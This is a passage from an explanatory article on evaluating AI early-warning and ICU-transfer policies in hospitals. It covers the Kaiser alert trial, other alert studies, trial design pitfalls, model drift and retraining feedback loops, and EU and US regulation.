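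The hospitals started the programme at different times, so the researchers could compare two groups of patients who reached the alert level. The intervention group reached it at hospitals where the programme was running, and the comparison group reached it at hospitals where the programme had not yet started and nobody received an alert. The researchers calculated both groups' scores from the stored records.

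Patients died within 30 days of reaching the alert level in 15.8% of the 15,487 intervention stays and 20.4% of the 28,462 comparison stays. After adjusting for differences between patients and hospitals and for the long-term trend in mortality, the risk of death was 16% lower with the programme (95% confidence interval 10% to 22%). Escobar and colleagues estimate that the programme prevented 3.0 deaths per 1,000 eligible patients. They also report 520 deaths prevented per year, but 3.0 per 1,000 among 153,000 annual stays is about 460.

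The trial was only partly randomised. The researchers randomised the starting order for the three hospitals where they expected the most deaths and other outcomes. These three hospitals supplied almost half of the intervention stays. The order for the other 16 depended on geography and on when the implementation teams were available.

The researchers also counted patients as survivors if the study ended before their 30 days were complete. By then every hospital was using the programme, so this assumption favoured the intervention group. The bias was probably small, because an analysis of survival time gave almost the same result, a 17% lower risk.

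The cause of the improvement is less certain. The researchers found no clinically significant differences in treatments, vital-sign measurements or resuscitation orders, and they could not rule out a broader change in hospital culture as the cause.

### Why this does not support automatic transfer

Deaths fell even though patients in the intervention group were 9% less likely, after adjustment, to enter the ICU within 30 days of an alert. The programme therefore did not lower mortality by sending more people to intensive care, though some patients may still have benefited from an earlier transfer.

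In the study, only 17.7% of the intervention stays included any time in the ICU. Transferring every patient who reached the alert level would have been a very different intervention. The score produces about one new alert per day for every 35 patients, so a hospital with 210 ward patients would have about six alerts a day. Transferring all six patients each day, for two days each, would fill 12 ICU beds on average.

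The staff who handled the alerts also had options that the transfer model lacks. A nurse could find an explanation for the score in the chart, and a physician could treat the patient on the ward. In the model, an urgent assessment followed by treatment on the ward would count as "waiting". Patients in the intervention group were less likely to die without a referral to palliative care. Kaiser Permanente credits the working procedures and cooperation among staff as well as the software.

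Escobar and colleagues checked whether the programme harmed other patients, since attention to one patient can take staff away from another. Among ward patients who never reached the alert level, mortality was about the same with the programme as without it (relative risk 0.97, 95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.02), although patients left hospital very slightly later with it. This is reassuring for a programme that reduced ICU admissions, but a policy that filled the ICU could affect other patients differently.

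### Alerts at other hospitals

Evaluations elsewhere have had mixed results. One of the larger trials tested CONCERN, a system that estimates risk from nurses' records. Researchers randomised 74 hospital units with about 60,000 admissions, according to NEJM Journal Watch. Patients in the alert group had a higher rate of unanticipated ICU transfer, according to CU Anschutz's *Nurses Power AI Model to Improve Care of Hospitalized Patients*, which interprets this as timely escalation. In another randomised trial, *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024), software analysed heart tracings from 15,965 patients and warned physicians about those at high risk of death.

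The Hospitalist describes a study of the Epic Deterioration Index, a score built into a widely used hospital record system. An alert went to nurses and physicians when a patient's score reached 65. The researchers compared patients just above that level with patients just below it, since the two groups should have been similar apart from the alert.

Escobar and colleagues also discuss two evaluations with disappointing results. Kollef and colleagues ran a randomised trial of alerts to a rapid-response team, and Bedoya and colleagues studied an automated version of the National Early Warning Score.

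| Evaluation | Deaths | ICU admission or other escalation |
|---|---|---|
| Advance Alert Monitor | 16% lower risk | 9% lower risk of ICU admission |
| CONCERN | 0.55% with alerts, 0.95% without | 24.9% higher rate of unanticipated ICU transfer |
| Heart-tracing alerts | Lower at 90 days | More intensive care |
| Epic index, patients near the alert level | No reduction | Escalations 10.4 percentage points lower |
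| Kollef and colleagues | No change | No change in ICU admission |
| Bedoya and colleagues | No change | No change in ICU admission |

In the Epic study, "escalation" includes cardiac arrests and calls to a rapid-response team as well as ICU transfers. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction runs from 0.8 to 20.1 points, so the effect could be very small.

In the three evaluations with fewer deaths, ICU use rose in two and fell in the third. The number of transfers alone therefore cannot show whether a programme works. More transfers may mean that staff recognise deterioration sooner or that they move people who do not need intensive care.

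The null results have more than one explanation. Bedoya and colleagues found that nurses largely ignored the score and that frequent alerts frustrated clinicians. But Kollef and colleagues sent their alerts to a response team and still found no fall in mortality, although patients left hospital sooner. An organised response may be necessary, but it does not guarantee fewer deaths. The Kollef trial was much smaller than the Kaiser study and could have missed a modest benefit.

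Simple before-and-after comparisons tend to show better results. *RWJBarnabas AI study links early warnings to lower mortality* (Perry, 2026) reports that deaths among 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 hospitals fell from 23.1% to 18.6% after the launch of the Epic index. The odds of death fell by 24%, or by 18% after adjustment for patients' risk. Differences between the patients thus account for about a quarter of the 24% fall, and other changes at the hospitals could account for more. The University of Toronto's *AI tool reduces risk of unexpected hospital deaths by 26 per cent* describes a similar improvement after the CHARTWatch system was launched on one hospital's general medicine ward.

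### From silent running to a trial

The first step toward using a transfer policy is a silent trial, in which the software makes recommendations from live data but does not show them to clinicians. This can reveal problems that are not apparent in historical records. For example, a database may list a blood test result under 10:00, when the sample was taken, even though the result was not available until 11:30. A policy developed on that database would have used the result earlier than it could on the ward.

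*Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* reports testing a risk score first on 1,769,461 past admissions and then on new patients in 2023 and 2024. A hospital testing a transfer policy should also count how many beds the policy's recommendations would have required each hour, and how many were free.

The second step is to compare the policy with clinicians, as the IntelliLung study does for ventilator settings. For transfers, the hospital should record when clinicians first favoured a move and when the policy first recommended one, because these times may differ by 12 hours even if both would transfer the patient. It should also look closely at patients whom only one of them would transfer. The comparison can't show which decision was right when they differ, and a policy that always matched the clinicians would add nothing.

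Only a trial can show whether following the policy helps. Veeva's *Real Time Noma Evaluation* describes a useful trial design for alerts, in which the software generates alerts in both groups but reveals them in only one. Researchers can then compare patients with the same predicted risk.

In *A randomized controlled trial of artificial intelligence-based analytics for clinical deterioration*, Keim-Malpass, Ratcliffe and colleagues (2026) randomised groups of beds in an 85-bed heart ward, covering 10,422 patient visits. Staff saw a display of each patient's changing risk for one group but not the other, and the trial did not require them to respond in any particular way. The protocol, *Predictive Monitoring–Impact in Acute Care Cardiology Trial (PM-IMPACCT)*, called for new random assignments every two months so that lasting differences between beds would not distort the result.

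Randomising patients or beds within one hospital can bias a trial of a transfer policy because both groups compete for the same ICU. Suppose that 4% of 2,000 ward patients would die under usual care, and researchers assign half of them to a policy that transfers more people early. In the policy group, 36 patients die instead of 40. But these patients fill ICU beds that the other group needs, so 44 patients die in that group instead of 40. The researchers would report that the policy lowers mortality from 4.4% to 3.6%, although 80 patients died in total, as many as would have died without it.

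Researchers can avoid this by randomising whole hospitals, or by switching each hospital between the policy and usual care every few weeks. The analysis should leave out the first days after each switch, because the ICU still has patients admitted in the previous period. If every hospital will eventually adopt the policy, researchers can randomise the order in which the hospitals start.

The trial should count deaths among all patients who might need an ICU bed, including those in the emergency department and those already in intensive care. It should also measure ICU occupancy, early discharges to free a bed, readmissions, cancelled operations and waiting times. Researchers would need about 80,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 2.2% to 2.0%. They would need more if they randomised hospitals instead of individual patients, because patients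 at the same hospital tend to have similar outcomes.

Researchers should set the stopping rules before the first patient enters the trial. If they test for a difference at five points during the trial and stop at the first result with p < 0.05, the chance of a false positive rises from 5% to about 14%. They can prevent this by requiring much stronger evidence at the early checks. An independent committee should decide whether to stop, because the developers have an interest in continuing.

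Operational failures need separate rules that trigger a faster response. The hospital might pause the policy at once if laboratory data stop arriving, or within two weeks if early discharges rise by a quarter. It should also decide in advance what staff will do when the software is off.

### Changes after launch

A policy can pass a trial and fail later because the hospital changes. Suppose an ICU closes six of its 30 beds because of a nursing shortage. The risk score is as accurate as before, so routine accuracy checks find no problem. But each bed is now more valuable, and the hospital will transfer too many patients to the ICU if it keeps the threshold chosen for 30 beds. It should recompute the policy whenever the number of staffed beds changes for more than a short time.

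Changes in the patient population can also make the policy wrong. During a flu epidemic, a patient with a score of 7 may be more likely to crash than earlier patients with that score. Staff should therefore repeat the comparison of predicted and observed crash rates every month. The comparison can include only patients who stay on the ward, because nobody can observe whether a transferred patient would have crashed there.

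A technical update can alter a policy. At Kaiser's two pilot hospitals, clinicians saw new scores every six hours. For the 19 later hospitals, Kaiser switched to hourly monitoring and moved the calculation to another system. The alert threshold was still an 8% risk, but it was now displayed as a score of 5. A transfer rule still set at 8 would have missed many patients. A table of six-hour transition probabilities would also need replacing before a model could support hourly decisions.

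Moving a model to another hospital carries a similar risk. Hadweh and colleagues describe the Epic Sepsis Model, which many hospitals had adopted before an independent evaluation found that it detected only 33% of sepsis cases and that only 12% of its alerts were correct.

### When clinicians ignore or over-trust the advice

Clinicians learn to ignore a system that often gives false alerts. Kaiser tried to prevent this by having remote nurses review the alerts, and spread the cost over 21 hospitals. Escobar and colleagues doubt that many smaller hospitals could afford such a service.

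The opposite danger is automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's advice. At its alert level, Kaiser's score has a sensitivity of only 49%, so it misses about half of the deteriorations it is supposed to predict. Nurses who take the absence of an alert as proof that a patient is safe may stop raising concerns they would have raised before. Training should include cases that the system missed.

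Clinicians can therefore save more lives by rejecting some of the advice. Suppose a policy recommends 100 ICU transfers. For 80 of these patients, a transfer raises the chance of survival by 5 percentage points. For the other 20, who are too frail for intensive treatment, it lowers the chance by 5 points. If clinicians follow every recommendation, they save three lives on average (4 − 1). If they reject half of the recommendations at random, they save 1.5. But if they reject 15 of the 20 harmful transfers and only five of the helpful ones, they save 3.5. A hospital should record why clinicians reject recommendations rather than only set a target for compliance.

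Confounding also distorts comparisons of patients whose clinicians followed the advice with those whose clinicians did not. Hadweh and colleagues discuss a sepsis alert called TREWS, for which in-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours than when they did not. But clinicians may respond more slowly on overcrowded nights or to patients whose illness is hard to diagnose, and these conditions could themselves raise mortality.

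### When good care hides a risk

Alerts also change the data that developers later use to retrain the model. Suppose a ward treats 10,000 patients a year, and 1,000 of them breathe unusually fast. Before the hospital introduces alerts, 20% of these patients crash, compared with 2% of the others. The first model learns to predict crashes from fast breathing and alerts staff. Early treatment then prevents nine in ten of these crashes, which lowers the rate among fast-breathing patients to 2%, the same as among the others.

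| Year | Response to fast breathing | Crashes among 1,000 patients who breathe fast | Crashes among 9,000 others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before alerts | Usual care | 200 (20%) | 180 (2%) |
| First model | Alert and early treatment | 20 (2%) | 180 (2%) |
| Retrained model | No alert | 200 (20%) | 180 (2%) |

In the second year's data, patients who breathe fast crash no more often than anyone else, so when the developers retrain the model on that data, it stops treating fast breathing as a sign of risk. Staff stop receiving the alerts, early treatment stops, and 180 more patients crash the next year. If the developers retrain the model on the third year's data, it will link fast breathing to crashes again, and the cycle can start over.

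The same error can enter a transfer model through the transition probabilities. If staff treat patients on the ward after an alert, the records list them as having waited. Their low crash rate lowers $\hat T_{i,CR}$, which makes waiting look safe even without the treatment. If the hospital instead transfers everyone at a certain score, the new records contain no patients who waited at that score.

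Developers can reduce the problem by recording each alert and what staff did afterwards, then modelling "wait with early treatment" and "wait with usual care" as different actions. This works only if enough patients receive usual care and the records include the factors that led staff to treat the others differently.

A hospital could also withhold alerts from a small, randomly chosen group of patients. If it did this for 50 of the patients who breathe fast, about 10 would crash, and the model could still learn that their risk is roughly 20%. Only one would have crashed with early treatment, so withholding the alerts would cause about nine extra crashes. That is hard to justify once a trial has shown that the alerts help. Before then, a staggered launch provides similar data, because hospitals still waiting to start are treating patients without the alerts. Developers should keep those data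 and check any retrained model against them. If the new version no longer treats a known danger sign as a risk, clinicians should have to approve the change.

### Rules in the European Union and the United States

The EU AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) places its most detailed duties on high-risk systems. As adopted in 2024, it has two routes by which a transfer model could be classed as high-risk. One is Annex III, a list of high-risk uses that includes "emergency healthcare patient triage systems". This would cover software that ranks patients in an emergency department. It is less clear whether it covers transfers from a ward, because the Act does not define triage.

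The other route is Article 6, which covers AI systems that are medical devices, or safety components of them, if an independent body must assess the device. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software that informs treatment decisions normally needs such an assessment, and the device's class rises with the harm a wrong decision could cause. A commercial product that recommends ICU transfers would probably be classed as high-risk by this route.

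The EU has postponed these duties. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by The National Law Review in July 2026, the amending law took effect on 27 July. It moved the date for the uses in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the date for products such as medical devices from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Medical device law applies in the meantime.

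Several of the duties address the failures described above. Providers must design a high-risk system so that a person can oversee it, override it and remain aware of automation bias. They must also monitor its performance after launch. If the system keeps learning in use, they must reduce the risk that its biased outputs distort its later inputs. Hospitals that use such a system must assign suitably trained people to oversee it.

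In the United States, federal law exempts some clinical decision support from regulation as a medical device. The software must meet four conditions:

- It does not process medical images or signals, such as a continuous heart tracing.
- It displays or analyses medical information.
- It supports recommendations to health professionals.
- It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation independently, without relying mainly on the software.

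The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it interprets these conditions in its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, which it revised in January 2026. The revision is more lenient towards software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate. But urgency still counts against an exemption, because a clinician who must act immediately has little time to review the reasons for a recommendation.

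A transfer policy that uses continuous monitor signals would therefore not meet the first condition, and a neural network that outputs only "transfer now" would have difficulty meeting the last. A threshold on a score is more likely to meet the last condition if clinicians can see the measurements behind the score and have time to check them. Kaiser's alerts give up to 12 hours' warning, whereas a recommendation to move a patient within minutes would be much closer to the urgent decisions that concern the FDA.

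If the software counts as a device, retraining it can require another FDA review. The manufacturer can avoid some of these reviews with a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA approves in advance. The plan specifies which changes the manufacturer may make, how it will test them and what results a new version must achieve before release. For a transfer model, those tests could include data from before the launch, so a version that had learned to ignore fast breathing would fail.
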